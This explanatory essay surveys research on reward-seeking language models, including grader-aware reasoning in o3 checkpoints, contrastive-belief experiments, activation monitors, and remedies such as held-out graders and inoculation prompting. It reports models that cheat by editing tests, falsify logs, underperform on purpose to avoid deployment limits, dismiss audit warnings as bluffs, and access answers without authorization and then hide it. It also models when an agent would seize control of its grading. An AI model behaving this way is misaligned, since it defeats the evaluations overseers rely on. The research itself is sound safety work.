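The model's incentives made a clearer difference. In another test, the model answered questions after learning that a score above a threshold would block its deployment. Its reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly over training, but not when the experimenters reversed the rule so that a score below the threshold would block deployment. The model was told in both versions that it was being evaluated, so a habit of commenting on evaluations can't explain the increase.

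Late in training, the model also used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" more often, and it increasingly used them to refer to something outside the story. A search of its reasoning for only the word "grader" would have missed these cases.

In tests that gave the model a command line and an opportunity to please a grader, its checkpoints searched for grading scripts or answer keys in roughly a quarter to a third of samples, and the late checkpoint did so more often than the early one. A Bayes-adaptive agent would also investigate its grader if the information were worth the effort, but nobody measured whether it was in these tests.

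More thought about graders did not lead to consistently better or worse behavior. In the survey test, the rate of misaligned actions rose and fell over training without a significant net change. The metagaming results show that the model represents graders, which it would have to do if it wanted reward (description A). But it might also think about graders to work out what this task's goal is (B), or because passing the test serves some other goal (C).

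The safety training that came next had mixed effects. In a test with an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 percent of samples. In Log Falsification, it fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. In the test where a high score blocks deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 percent and misaligned actions from 1.7 to 10.8 percent.

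The large drop in Log Falsification could mean that the model learned to act well for good reasons, or that it stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell which. Their method depends on what the model writes, so it can't detect a model that metagames silently. Written metagaming is rare in everyday use. They confirmed it in about 0.01 percent of sampled internal conversations with OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and in about 0.03 percent of the model's turns in sampled ChatGPT conversations.

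### A reward hint against a direct request

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* uses a prompt without a story, in which a stray field attaches a reward to the kind of number that the user did not ask for. The wording of the request strongly affected the results, but with every wording the late checkpoint followed this hint more often than either the early checkpoint or the released o3.

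One objection is that the hint is so conspicuous that a model might assume it is there to be used. The earlier finding that the model ignored the field when it was named "cost" or "loss" counts against this. The experimenters also wrote the hint in Brainfuck, a notoriously hard-to-read programming language, and the late checkpoint decoded it by reasoning alone and then followed it. This shows how much work the model would do to read the hint, but it does less to answer the objection, because a block of strange code in a simple request is also conspicuous.

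The model might also have been confused about what the user wanted, so the experimenters told it, in increasingly emphatic terms, that following the hint would be misaligned and that they did not want it to do so. The late checkpoint still followed the hint in some samples. Confusion explains these cases poorly, though it may explain part of the original result.

The experimenters then added a notice that a certain percentage of responses would have to pass a check for compliance with the user's instructions. Suppose a response that goes through the check earns 1 for obeying the user and 0 for following the hint, and that the reverse holds for all other responses. If the model believes all this and the audit rate is a, then

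expected reward for following the hint = 1 − a

expected reward for obeying the user = a

A reward-seeking model should stop following the hint once the audit rate passes 50 percent. The late checkpoint responded somewhat to the rate, but it sometimes followed the hint even when an audit was almost certain. Either it didn't believe the notice or it wasn't weighing rewards in this way. Its reasoning in a related test supports the first explanation. In that test, the prompt warned that a human would read the reasoning behind any violation, and the model often convinced itself that the warning was a bluff. In one sample it argued that the dataset was too large for anyone to review.

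These results count against a version of C in which the model's fixed goal is to do what users ask. They don't distinguish A from B, because a model that takes its goal for each task from reward cues would produce the same number. They also make one version of D less plausible, in which the model has no goal and only a fixed response to a familiar cue, because a translation into Brainfuck would probably stop that response.

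Researchers disagree about the motive behind this behavior. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that an idealized reward-seeker is probably noticeable at first, for instance through experiments called "honest tests". A commenter on the toy environment thought it worked like such a test. A model with a hidden long-term goal would be foolish to reveal its misalignment for one number, so a model that follows the hint is probably seeking reward in the current episode.

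One of the researchers replied that capabilities training had not penalized the model for looking misaligned. The model also often concluded that nobody would catch it, or that its developers wanted it to follow the hint. Even a schemer would risk little, since developers are unlikely to retrain a model heavily over such a small offense. The researcher added that a model might first seek reward to protect a long-term goal and later seek it by habit, without thinking of that goal.

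Redwood Research adds that an AI might want reinforcement for each separate action, or want its developers to deploy it regardless of the reward it gets. A model with either motive could also follow the hint.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a checkpoint opposite beliefs about the grader by training them on invented documents. For each belief, a language model wrote about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers, and one copy learned to predict their text. One belief was that OpenAI's automatic code grader gives higher scores to list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never show a model acting on it, because the checkpoint might then simply imitate that model.

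Each copy also learns that another party wants the opposite of what the grader wants. If it learned only that the grader likes comprehensions, it might infer that users like them too and write them for the users' sake. In an early experiment, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that European law favored comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and wrote comprehensions. The other party is users, OpenAI's leadership or European Union law. The law serves as a control because a model has little reason to care about it when writing code.

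The two copies learn the same two preferences with the parties swapped. If f is a feature such as comprehensions, then

grader gap = (rate of f when the grader wants f and the other party wants the opposite) − (rate of f when the other party wants f and the grader wants the opposite)

The gap is 100 percentage points for a model that always follows the grader, −100 for one that always follows the other party, and 0 for one that ignores both. Højmark and colleagues usually convert each rate p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), before subtracting, because a rate that starts near 0 or 100 percent has little room to move.

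They measured the gap at four checkpoints with three choices of coding style that have no right answer: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotes, and whether a program handles errors or stops at them. Across 14 coding tests, the average gap rose from the earliest to the latest checkpoint whichever party opposed the grader. The posterior probability of a rise rounded to 1.000 in all three cases. When neither of the opposing parties was the grader, the gap changed comparatively little, so the model did not just become more responsive to any authority the documents described.

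The rise varied by task. On short Python tasks, the probability that the grader's advantage had grown was 1.000 against every opponent. On tasks that combine coding with an ethical dilemma, the probability that its advantage over users had grown was only 0.171, so it probably shrank. On ordinary programming exercises, the probabilities ranged from 0.598 to 0.806, which is weak evidence of any change.

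### Honesty that depends on the grader

Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment using honesty instead of quotation marks, which matter little to anyone. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. In the test, the model can finish a coding task only with a particular editing tool, but to get the access it needs, it must promise a supervisor never to use that tool. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

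| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

A second test, based on Log Falsification, also showed a small gap at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint.

The late checkpoint broke promises about as often before it trained on any documents, so the figure of 87 percent does not mean that the documents taught it to break them. Almost all of the change came from the copy that learned that the grader rewards honesty, which then mostly kept its promises. The late checkpoint had apparently been acting as if completion was what counted, and it became honest when it believed that honesty would score better.

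These results are harder to reconcile with C than the toy environment is, at least if the fixed goal is to do what OpenAI's leadership wants. The documents stated the leadership's wishes, and the late checkpoint mostly acted against them. The results also count against a form of D in which training left the model with fixed habits, since the same checkpoint behaved in opposite ways after learning opposite things about the grader. B remains possible, because a model that takes its goal for each task from what it believes the grader rewards would adopt "finish the task" in one copy and "be honest" in the other.

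Højmark and colleagues checked whether the gap measures what it should by testing the method on models they had trained to please a known party. They trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. The copy trained to please the grader favoured it over users by 81 points. On the other three tests, the copy trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The original model leaned that way too, and training had moved the copy towards users on every test.

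Redwood Research supplied two other models, which had learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. On short Python tasks with comprehensions as the feature, the average grader gap was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for the version that cheats. For Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. Redwood's impression was that the Kimi model had absorbed the training less strongly. The invented documents never mention the tricks these models used, so learning to cheat in one way seems to have made them more responsive to graders in general.

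### Recall, salience and other explanations

The grader gap could grow without the grader having a stronger influence, because the late checkpoint may just be better at recalling the documents when they are relevant. It mentions them more often in its reasoning than the early checkpoint does. In ten of the tests, among the longest fifth of the samples, about 11 percent mentioned the relevant preferences at the late checkpoint, compared with about 1 percent at the early one.

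Højmark and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only samples in which the model had recalled a preference correctly. The gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 against each of the three parties. But this check rests on few samples, because at most 1.1 percent of the early checkpoint's samples qualified in each of those ten tests.

The check also leaves a problem of salience. When the model's reasoning mentioned a preference from the documents, it was almost always the grader's. A model that doesn't think of the leadership's wishes can't weigh them against the grader's. The gap may thus partly measure which party comes to mind, whereas A is a claim about which party the model would follow with both in mind. In at least one transcript the late checkpoint did have both in mind. It recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that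 the tests would decide its grade, and broke the promise. (The paper presents this transcript as a hand-picked example.)

A model may recall some facts better than others because of what it cares about. The copy that had trained to please the leadership learned that the leadership wanted loops and that European law called for comprehensions. It answered 99 percent of questions about the leadership's preference correctly, but only 31 percent of those about the law. In 18 percent of its answers about the law, it recalled both preferences and then gave the leadership's, reasoning that the leadership would want this. When trained only on the documents about the law, it answered those questions correctly almost every time. This shows that a strong loyalty can suppress recall of a competing preference, but not that this happened in o3.

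Another possibility is that "grader" is closer in meaning to programming than "leadership" is, so a model that thinks harder about code also thinks more about graders. A good test would set the grader against Python's official style guide, but Højmark and colleagues haven't run it. However, they found rising gaps in most tests that place the code in a moral conflict, where the subject is not only programming.

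The model could also have recognized that the documents were invented. Automated searches of about 80,000 samples, followed by manual review, found only one in which a model suspected that the information was a trick. These searches would miss any doubts that the model didn't write down.

Training on documents does seem necessary. When the experimenters stated the preferences in the prompt instead, both o3 checkpoints leaned towards the grader, but the late one did not consistently lean further than the early one. The newer model GPT-5.5 leaned towards the grader by 19 and 40 points in two comparisons, but leaned against it by 9 and 5 points after the experimenters added a short label to the prompt that called the task a "subtle bug". Because one line can reverse the result, the prompt-based test is of little use for measuring how a disposition grows.

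The study's main limits are that it covers one training run and mostly short tasks, and that each result comes from a single round of training on documents. Five repetitions of one setting on a smaller model gave rates within 6 points of one another, but their sets of documents overlapped by more than 80 percent. Training on the documents could also have changed the checkpoints in ways that nobody checked for.

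### Task cues, reflexes and everyday use

Some critics object to the concept of metagaming because a capable model will naturally ask who wrote a prompt and why. They see no clear line between thinking within a prompt's scenario and thinking outside it, and they read the long, winding transcripts as a model trying to make sense of an ambiguous request. One of the researchers accepts that the concept is loose but replies that many cases are clear enough, such as a model that avoids cheating on an engineering task because a monitor might be watching. The researchers also don't regard metagaming as misaligned in itself. They looked for signs that the late checkpoint had adopted a malicious character and found none.

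A related objection is that a model may think of a grader by association whenever a prompt looks like a task. Text about schools and exams links phrases like "solve this correctly" to grading, and reinforcement learning tasks often contain visible tests. The behavior could well start this way, but that doesn't make it harmless or fixed. If acting on the association earns reward, training will strengthen it and produce a reward-inferring agent. The objection is stronger as a prediction about where the behavior occurs, because a model that needs such cues may behave differently without them.

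Other critics accept the results with contrastive beliefs but doubt that they describe the models people use. The latest models are good at open-ended discussions of software design, which have no answer key. A model that always worked out a scoring rule and maximized its score would be nearly useless for these discussions. The latest models also have faults, such as verbal tics, that often continue after a user objects. A model that flexibly pursued approval would drop them, so these faults look more like reflexes, which fits D.

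Defenders of the research reply that models cheat fairly often in everyday coding, and some users report that the cheating is worse in long tasks that a model does on its own. The defenders add that developers train models with graders that judge quality against detailed criteria. If a model can't guess exactly what such a grader checks, the easiest way to score well may be to do good work. Helpful behavior in a design discussion would then also be compatible with A.

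The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property a model has on a particular range of inputs, and they allow that a model may think about graders in coding tasks but try to please users in ordinary chat. Such a model would fit A in some contexts and D in others.

### Grader awareness inside Claude models

Anthropic has looked for similar behavior in its Claude models with methods that don't rely on written reasoning. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) describes a monitor that reads the model's internal activations. The monitor found signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of a sample of training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

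Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) reports that a tool that translates activations into text found unspoken grader awareness, mainly in coding environments where the model could exploit the grader. Most of the time this seemed to be a passive belief that someone would grade the work, but in some cases the model seemed to be acting to satisfy the grader. Simpler detectors, called linear probes, supported these findings, but another method for finding concepts inside a network failed to detect grader awareness.

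Anthropic then suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader while the model worked. The model earned less reward and showed fewer of the habits that graders encourage, so the representation affects behavior. But these habits mostly concerned style and presentation, and suppressing the representation caused no serious misbehavior. The representation was also less active in normal use than in training. When Anthropic made training environments look more like normal use, some of the habits changed considerably although grader awareness fell only modestly, so they must have other causes too.

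The finding that the representation affects behavior fits A. It also fits B, because a model could use what it knows about graders to choose a goal for the task. The habits with other causes fit D. Awareness of grading alone favors none of the descriptions, because a model can notice that someone will grade its work without caring about the grade.

In another case, Anthropic found while testing the earlier Claude Mythos Preview that the model had gained unauthorized access to the correct answers. The model then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A model that wanted only the highest score from an automatic grader would have submitted the perfect answers. Submitting the worse solution makes sense under A if the model expected to lose its reward when someone caught it, and under C if it wanted to avoid suspicion for another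 reason.

### Motives that reach beyond the current reward

An agent that wants only the current reward has no reason to care whether its developers deploy it later, but the released o3 sometimes behaved as if it cared. In the test where a high score blocks deployment, the misaligned action is to answer badly on purpose. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that o3 seemed to do this at least partly to avoid limits on its deployment or capabilities, and that the behavior persisted through many variations of the test.

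If correct answers earn credit, the simple form of A predicts that the model will give correct answers. C fits better if the model's fixed goal is one it can pursue only while it is in use. But A could still be true if the model believed that the test rewards holding back. A researcher on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* notes that the late checkpoint often reasoned its way to misaligned actions by concluding that its developers wanted to see whether it was cunning enough.

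Suppose a model did worse work on coding tasks it had ethical doubts about, even though they earned the same credit as other tasks. A model that wants reward would have the same reason to do well on both kinds of task. A model with a fixed goal that conflicts with those tasks might behave this way, as C would allow. So might a model that has no goal but has learned to work less hard when a task raises ethical doubts, which would fit D.

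An experiment with contrastive beliefs could help in both cases. One copy of the model would learn that graders reward full effort on the tasks in question, and the other would learn that they reward holding back. If both copies still held back equally often, beliefs about the grader would be an unlikely cause.

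## What a reward-inferring agent would do once deployed

During training, "whatever gets rewarded here" has a definite meaning because an algorithm credits some actions more than others. After deployment, there may be no such algorithm and therefore no credited reward. The weights still turn every context into an action, but the theory of Bayes-adaptive policies doesn't determine which action they will produce in contexts that arise only in deployment.

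### When nothing is credited

Suppose a company uses the coding model from the two-grader example on its own software. In training, a certain folder layout raised the probability of a tests-only grader to 0.75, which made the shortcut better than honest work. The company's folder happens to have the same layout, but nobody is grading.

The model may act as if it were still in training and take the shortcut. Description A (the agent wants reward) predicts this as long as the model assigns some probability to being in training, because its choice can affect its reward only during training.

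If the model has other motives too, its behavior depends on how it weighs them against reward. Redwood Research distinguishes agents that assume they are in training, whatever the evidence, from agents whose desire for reward weakens as training seems less likely. Suppose the model also cares about solving the user's problem, which adds 0.06 to the value of honest work and nothing to the shortcut. An agent that always assumes it is in training values the shortcut at 0.75 and honest work at 0.66, so it takes the shortcut. An agent that scales its desire for reward by the probability q of being in training values them at 0.75q and 0.60q + 0.06, so it works honestly whenever q is below 0.4. Training may favor the fixed assumption, because an agent without it will pursue reward less whenever it mistakes training for deployment. But this pressure is weak if the agent is never as sure during training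 that it is deployed as it will be once it actually is.

The model may also treat the user's wishes as evidence of what would be rewarded. Suppose a user asks for code that works for every input, and in training such requests appeared in 20 percent of tasks with a tests-only grader and 80 percent of tasks with a code-reading grader. The request lowers the model's probability of a tests-only grader from 0.75 to about 0.43, so honest work now has the higher expected reward. If the request had been equally common under both graders, the probability would stay at 0.75, and the model would take the shortcut against the user's wishes. An agent that wants reward can therefore serve users well without caring about them, provided that their wishes predicted reward well in training.

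Description B (a new goal in each task) also predicts that the model will follow the request if it has learned to take its goal from requests. The model would keep that goal even if it became certain that nothing it did was being rewarded. Under description C (one fixed goal in the world), the model does what users want if that is its goal, and otherwise cooperates only as far as its goal requires.

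Description D (no goal) predicts that the model will act out of habit. It takes the shortcut because its weights link the folder layout to the shortcut, and it will keep taking it after learning that nobody is grading, unless training happened to make its response depend on that information.

An agent that wants reward may also have no clear idea what to do when there is no grader. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, by researchers at Apollo Research, gives the example of a model that learns "the grader wants alignment and I want to please the grader", which leaves open what the model would do without a grader. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* adds that a capable agent with strong evidence that there is no reward might start reflecting on what to pursue instead, with unpredictable results.

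One experiment shows that a description of a grader can guide a model outside the range of its training. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) had the small model Qwen2.5-7B check users' answers to one-digit additions. A label in each prompt described how suggestible the evaluator was, on a scale that also set the reward for agreeing with a wrong answer. In training, this reward ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, while rejecting a wrong answer always earned 1, so agreeing sometimes earned a higher reward.

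At test time, the label described an evaluator who was not suggestible at all, which the model had never seen in training. The model wrongly agreed 21.6 percent of the time on average, compared with 47.9 percent after training without labels and 47.6 percent after training with shuffled ones. Six of the nine training runs learned to follow the label, and the other three stayed about as sycophantic as the original model. The result shows that a model can extrapolate from the graders described in training to a new one, though the task was very simple, and it fits A and B equally well.

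### Motives that survive training

Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, predicts an AI's motives with what he calls the behavioral selection model. Training strengthens the computations that lead to rewarded behavior, so a motive should survive if acting on it increases its influence over the AI's behavior.

The model places possible motives along a causal chain. The agent's actions affect test results and ratings, these determine the reward, the reward determines which motives have influence in deployment, and that influence has long-term effects on the world. Mallen uses the chain to describe three families of motives that could all earn the highest reward:

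- A fitness-seeker wants influence in deployment, or something just before it in the chain, such as reward.
- A schemer wants something further along the chain, such as power decades from now, and performs well in training so that it can pursue this goal later.
- A "kludge" is a mixture of narrower motives, such as passing tests in coding tasks and pleasing a rater in conversations.

A fitness-seeker that wants reward matches description A. A schemer is a case of C whose fixed goal gives it a reason to earn reward. A kludge can fit B or D, depending on whether its parts are goals or reflexes.

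In January 2026, Mallen further divided fitness-seekers by what they want. The table compares three types with a schemer. Its last column is about what Redwood calls an honest test, in which developers truthfully offer the model a high reward for behavior that will probably stop them from deploying it.

| Type | What it wants | Response to the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Seeker of reward on the episode | A high reward for the current episode | Accepts |
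| Seeker of return on the action | A high return for the action it is taking now | Accepts |
| Seeker of influence in deployment | To be the system that does the work after training | Refuses |
| Schemer | A later result, such as long-term power | Refuses |

Ordinary training can't distinguish these types. A language model usually gets a single reward R at the end of an episode, so without discounting, every action has the same return:

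Gₜ = R

In that case, an agent that wants a high return on its current action behaves exactly like one that wants a high reward for the episode. If reward is also the only thing that determines which motives survive, the influence seeker and the schemer have to earn the same reward.

The types of agent act differently when developers change the incentives. Suppose developers add an approval score to each action's return. If an action gains 0.3 in approval but lowers the final reward by 0.2, an agent that wants return on the action would take it, but one that wants only the final reward would not. Training would favor taking the action, and therefore the first motive.

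A seeker of influence resembles a schemer more closely, because both avoid behavior that would lead developers to withdraw them. But the seeker of influence wants influence for its own sake, and usually only while selection operates, such as during the current deployment, whereas a schemer wants what influence will later bring. Redwood Research suggests that training could turn a schemer into a fitness-seeker. The schemer's reasoning includes a rule to stop seeking reward when reward no longer serves its later goal, but this rule never applies during training, so it may fade.

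Developers also test models and reject those that misbehave, so which motives reach deployment depends on more than reward. This selects against agents that accept the offer in an honest test. It favors aligned models, but also influence-seekers and schemers, which refuse the offer so that they will be deployed. The test is therefore most useful when developers don't repeatedly adjust training until a model passes it. The model must also believe the offer, and training against the test could teach it to disbelieve the offer.

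### How long an episode lasts

How much of the future an agent cares about, if it wants reward on the episode, depends on what counts as its episode. Redwood defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward with the current one. By this definition, a whole trial in *RL²* is a single episode, because training optimizes the total return over the trial. One conversation can also contain two episodes. If a model does a task and then gets a separate reward for honestly reporting whether it cheated, the report is its own episode.

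A simple calculation shows why this matters for the scale of harm. Suppose an agent earns 0.6 per task by working normally. It could instead try to seize control of its grading, which would take as long as 100 tasks, succeed with probability 0.8 and then bring a reward of 1 for every remaining task. If it fails, it gets nothing. Over an episode of N tasks, the expected totals are

working normally: 0.6N

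seizing control: 0.8(N − 100)

Seizing control gives the agent more expected reward only when N, the number of tasks in an episode, is above 400. An agent that regards each task as an episode therefore has no reason to seize control, while one that regards a deployment of 10,000 tasks as a single episode expects a reward of 7,920 if it does and 6,000 if it doesn't. The two agents could have the same goal and the same abilities.

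Developers influence the length of an episode, perhaps unintentionally. If they continue training the agent during deployment, reward has a clear meaning during deployment and the agent has less reason to reflect on what to pursue. But if they credit each action with its estimated contribution to the success of the whole deployment, the agent may come to regard it all as one episode. An agent could also misjudge its episode's length, and it would then act on the length it believes in.

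### How dangerous such an agent would be

Fitness-seekers may pose limited danger, mainly because of what they want. Developers can easily give an agent a high score, so an agent that wants one has less reason to overthrow anybody than an agent that wants all the world's resources. Its goals also differ from one episode to the next, which makes it less likely to work with other copies of itself. Because many fitness-seekers have no reason to wait, Redwood Research expects them to misbehave visibly before they are capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

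Visible misbehavior helps only if developers respond to it well. If they penalize each instance they notice and continue training, they may select for agents that misbehave in less noticeable ways. It takes little to satisfy such an agent, which is also a weakness because anyone who can credibly promise it a high score might win its help. A much more capable agent might take control to secure its reward if it considered that more reliable than depending on people.

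Alignment tests can also fail to distinguish reward-seeking models from aligned ones. Suppose half of a company's candidate models are aligned, half seek reward, and both kinds pass an alignment test 98 percent of the time. A model that passes then has a 50 percent chance of being aligned, the same as before the test. If reward-seeking models passed only 40 percent of the time, that chance would rise to 71 percent. Højmark and colleagues warn that reward-seeking moves developers towards the first case, because such a model tries to do whatever the test's grader approves of. In their experiments, the late o3 checkpoint's honesty already depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded.

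Redwood also describes two risks that don't require the agent to plan a takeover at the start. First, a copy of the agent could adopt a more ambitious goal during deployment and spread it to other copies, for instance through shared notes. Second, the agent could do work that looks good wherever someone might check it and is poor everywhere else. Redwood thinks such work would harm AI safety research more than capabilities research, where experiments and benchmarks make bad work easier to detect.

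Of these risks, poor work is the best supported by current evidence, since models already cheat on tests. It also arises with short episodes and modest goals, so the argument that the danger is limited mostly does not apply to it. Takeover requires further assumptions about the agent's abilities and how far ahead it looks. Poor work can have other causes, however. Redwood notes that a model may lack the skill to do well on tasks where it got little feedback in training.

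### Retraining and held-out graders

In *What is inner alignment?*, Jan Leike proposes fixing this by retraining the policy on the new distribution with a reward that developers trust there. If the agent in the lamp example had learned to follow the blue lamp, retraining it on trials where the lamps often disagree would strongly favor following the red one. Nobody would need to find a reward function inside the network.

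Leike writes that to correct a badly generalized goal through retraining, developers have to be able to evaluate the agent's work in the new setting and notice that the setting has changed. Where mistakes could do serious harm, they also have to keep the agent out of dangerous situations until retraining has taken effect. The agent's own actions can change the setting, possibly faster than developers can update a reward model based on human feedback. Leike therefore claims only that if developers can provide a good reward, which they have to do anyway, they can also correct a goal that generalized badly.

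Retraining corrects behavior under all four descriptions, but it may not change the goal. Redwood Research expects fitness-seekers to need little retraining, because they only have to learn what is now rewarded. However, an agent that wants reward would still want it after retraining, so the problem would return in the next setting without a grader.

Developers can also keep a good grader out of training and use it only to check the result. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) does this in a small environment where a model has to combine numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model can edit both the file that states the problem and the file that tests the answer. Training rewards the model when the test passes. A separate check of the arithmetic, which training never uses, shows whether the model solved the original problem.

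Khalifa and colleagues put eight models straight into reinforcement learning, and only two learned to cheat. They then tried training models before reinforcement learning on about 15,600 examples from a stronger model, 1.2 percent of which involved cheating. With this added step, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B cheated in 80 to 90 percent of attempts at the peak of reinforcement learning and in over 96 percent in the final evaluation, while Llama 3.1-8B stayed near zero. In the models that cheated, the credited reward rose as real performance got worse, so developers who saw only the credited reward would have thought training was going well.

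A held-out grader can detect cheating but can't show why the model cheated. When Qwen2.5-7B cheated, it almost always rewrote the test, whereas a smaller model that had not seen the examples always changed the problem instead. This uniformity looks more like habit than a flexible search for reward, although the cheating also carried over to other coding tasks. The grader also stays informative only while developers keep it separate from training. If they train on its verdicts, or keep changing the training until its scores look good, they select for models that satisfy it too.

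### Giving the model a harmless reason to cheat

Some remedies accept that training will sometimes reward cheating and try to change what the model learns from it. In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that cheating is allowed. They might say, for example, that it helps them find flaws in their tests. A model that cheats is then following instructions. When they deploy the model, they remove the permission and hope the cheating stops.

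For a reward-inferring agent, the permission to cheat is a cue about which task it faces. If every training task includes the permission, it carries no information, and a policy that ignores it and always cheats earns as much reward as one that reads it. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* suggests that training may even favor ignoring the prompt, because reading it takes extra computation. Redwood has also proposed making the cue informative by adding some training without the permission and with a grader that developers trust.

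A model that does learn the cue may respond to it too broadly. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on bad behavior with inoculation prompts. The models behaved well on standard tests but misbehaved when given prompts that resembled the inoculation prompt, even ones with the opposite meaning. The effect was smaller, but not zero, when the training examples came from the model itself or included reasoning.

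The same paper shows how large such a gap can be with a different remedy, diluting bad examples with good ones. GPT-4o trained on a mixture with 20 percent insecure code gave misaligned answers to under 0.4 percent of standard questions, but to 22.3 percent when the prompt asked for the answer in a code template. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tried to confine bad behavior to contexts marked with an invented token. Every related cue it tested raised misalignment, and the paper concludes that the bad behavior can occur without the token. Replacing the token with ordinary English synonyms often still triggered the behavior, as did negating the inoculation prompt, though the strength of the effect varied widely between training runs.

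Apollo's researchers expect inoculation to slow the growth of reward-seeking but not stop it, because training cannot reward a model for not trying to get a high reward. They add that inoculation might even speed up that growth in tasks where the model hadn't noticed any conflict between the reward and what its developers intended.

In Redwood's spillway proposal, developers try to give the model a safer motive before reinforcement learning begins. They teach it to want a high score on its current task and to believe what they tell it about scoring. If training then rewards cheating, it should strengthen this motive rather than a more dangerous one. In deployment, developers tell the model that it will get the maximum score whatever it does.

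Once the score is guaranteed, the shortcut in the coding example has a value of 1 and honest work has a value of 1 + 0.06, so the model's small wish to help leads it to choose honest work. This works only if the model wants to help. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* warns that if 10 percent of a model's motivation were ambitious and misaligned and the rest were easy to satisfy, satisfying the rest would leave the dangerous part in control of the model's behavior. A guaranteed score also doesn't stop a habit that never depended on the score.

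*Early-stage empirical work on “spillway motivations”* reports a first test with Llama 3.3 70B. The model first trained on invented documents about an AI with a spillway motive and on 200 examples of such an AI cheating. It then went through reinforcement learning on coding problems that each included one faulty test, so a correct program could not earn the reward, but a program that listed the expected answers could. The table shows how often models cheated when they no longer had a reason to.

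| Training | Cheating at test time |
|---|---|
| Spillway, with the 200 examples | About 10% |
| Spillway, without them | About 100% |
| Best general inoculation prompt | About 50% |
| Inoculation prompt that describes the exact trick | About 0% |

The comparison favors the spillway, because the models with inoculation prompts had no extra training beforehand. The 200 examples also used the trick that reinforcement learning later rewarded, and developers often couldn't know that trick in advance. With these examples, the model cheated in about 40 percent of training attempts at the start, so reinforcement learning had less to change.

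The model also cheated on simple problems with correct tests when it had no guaranteed score, even though an honest solution would have earned the maximum. An agent that only wanted a high score would have no reason to do this, so at least some of the cheating seems to be a habit learned in training.
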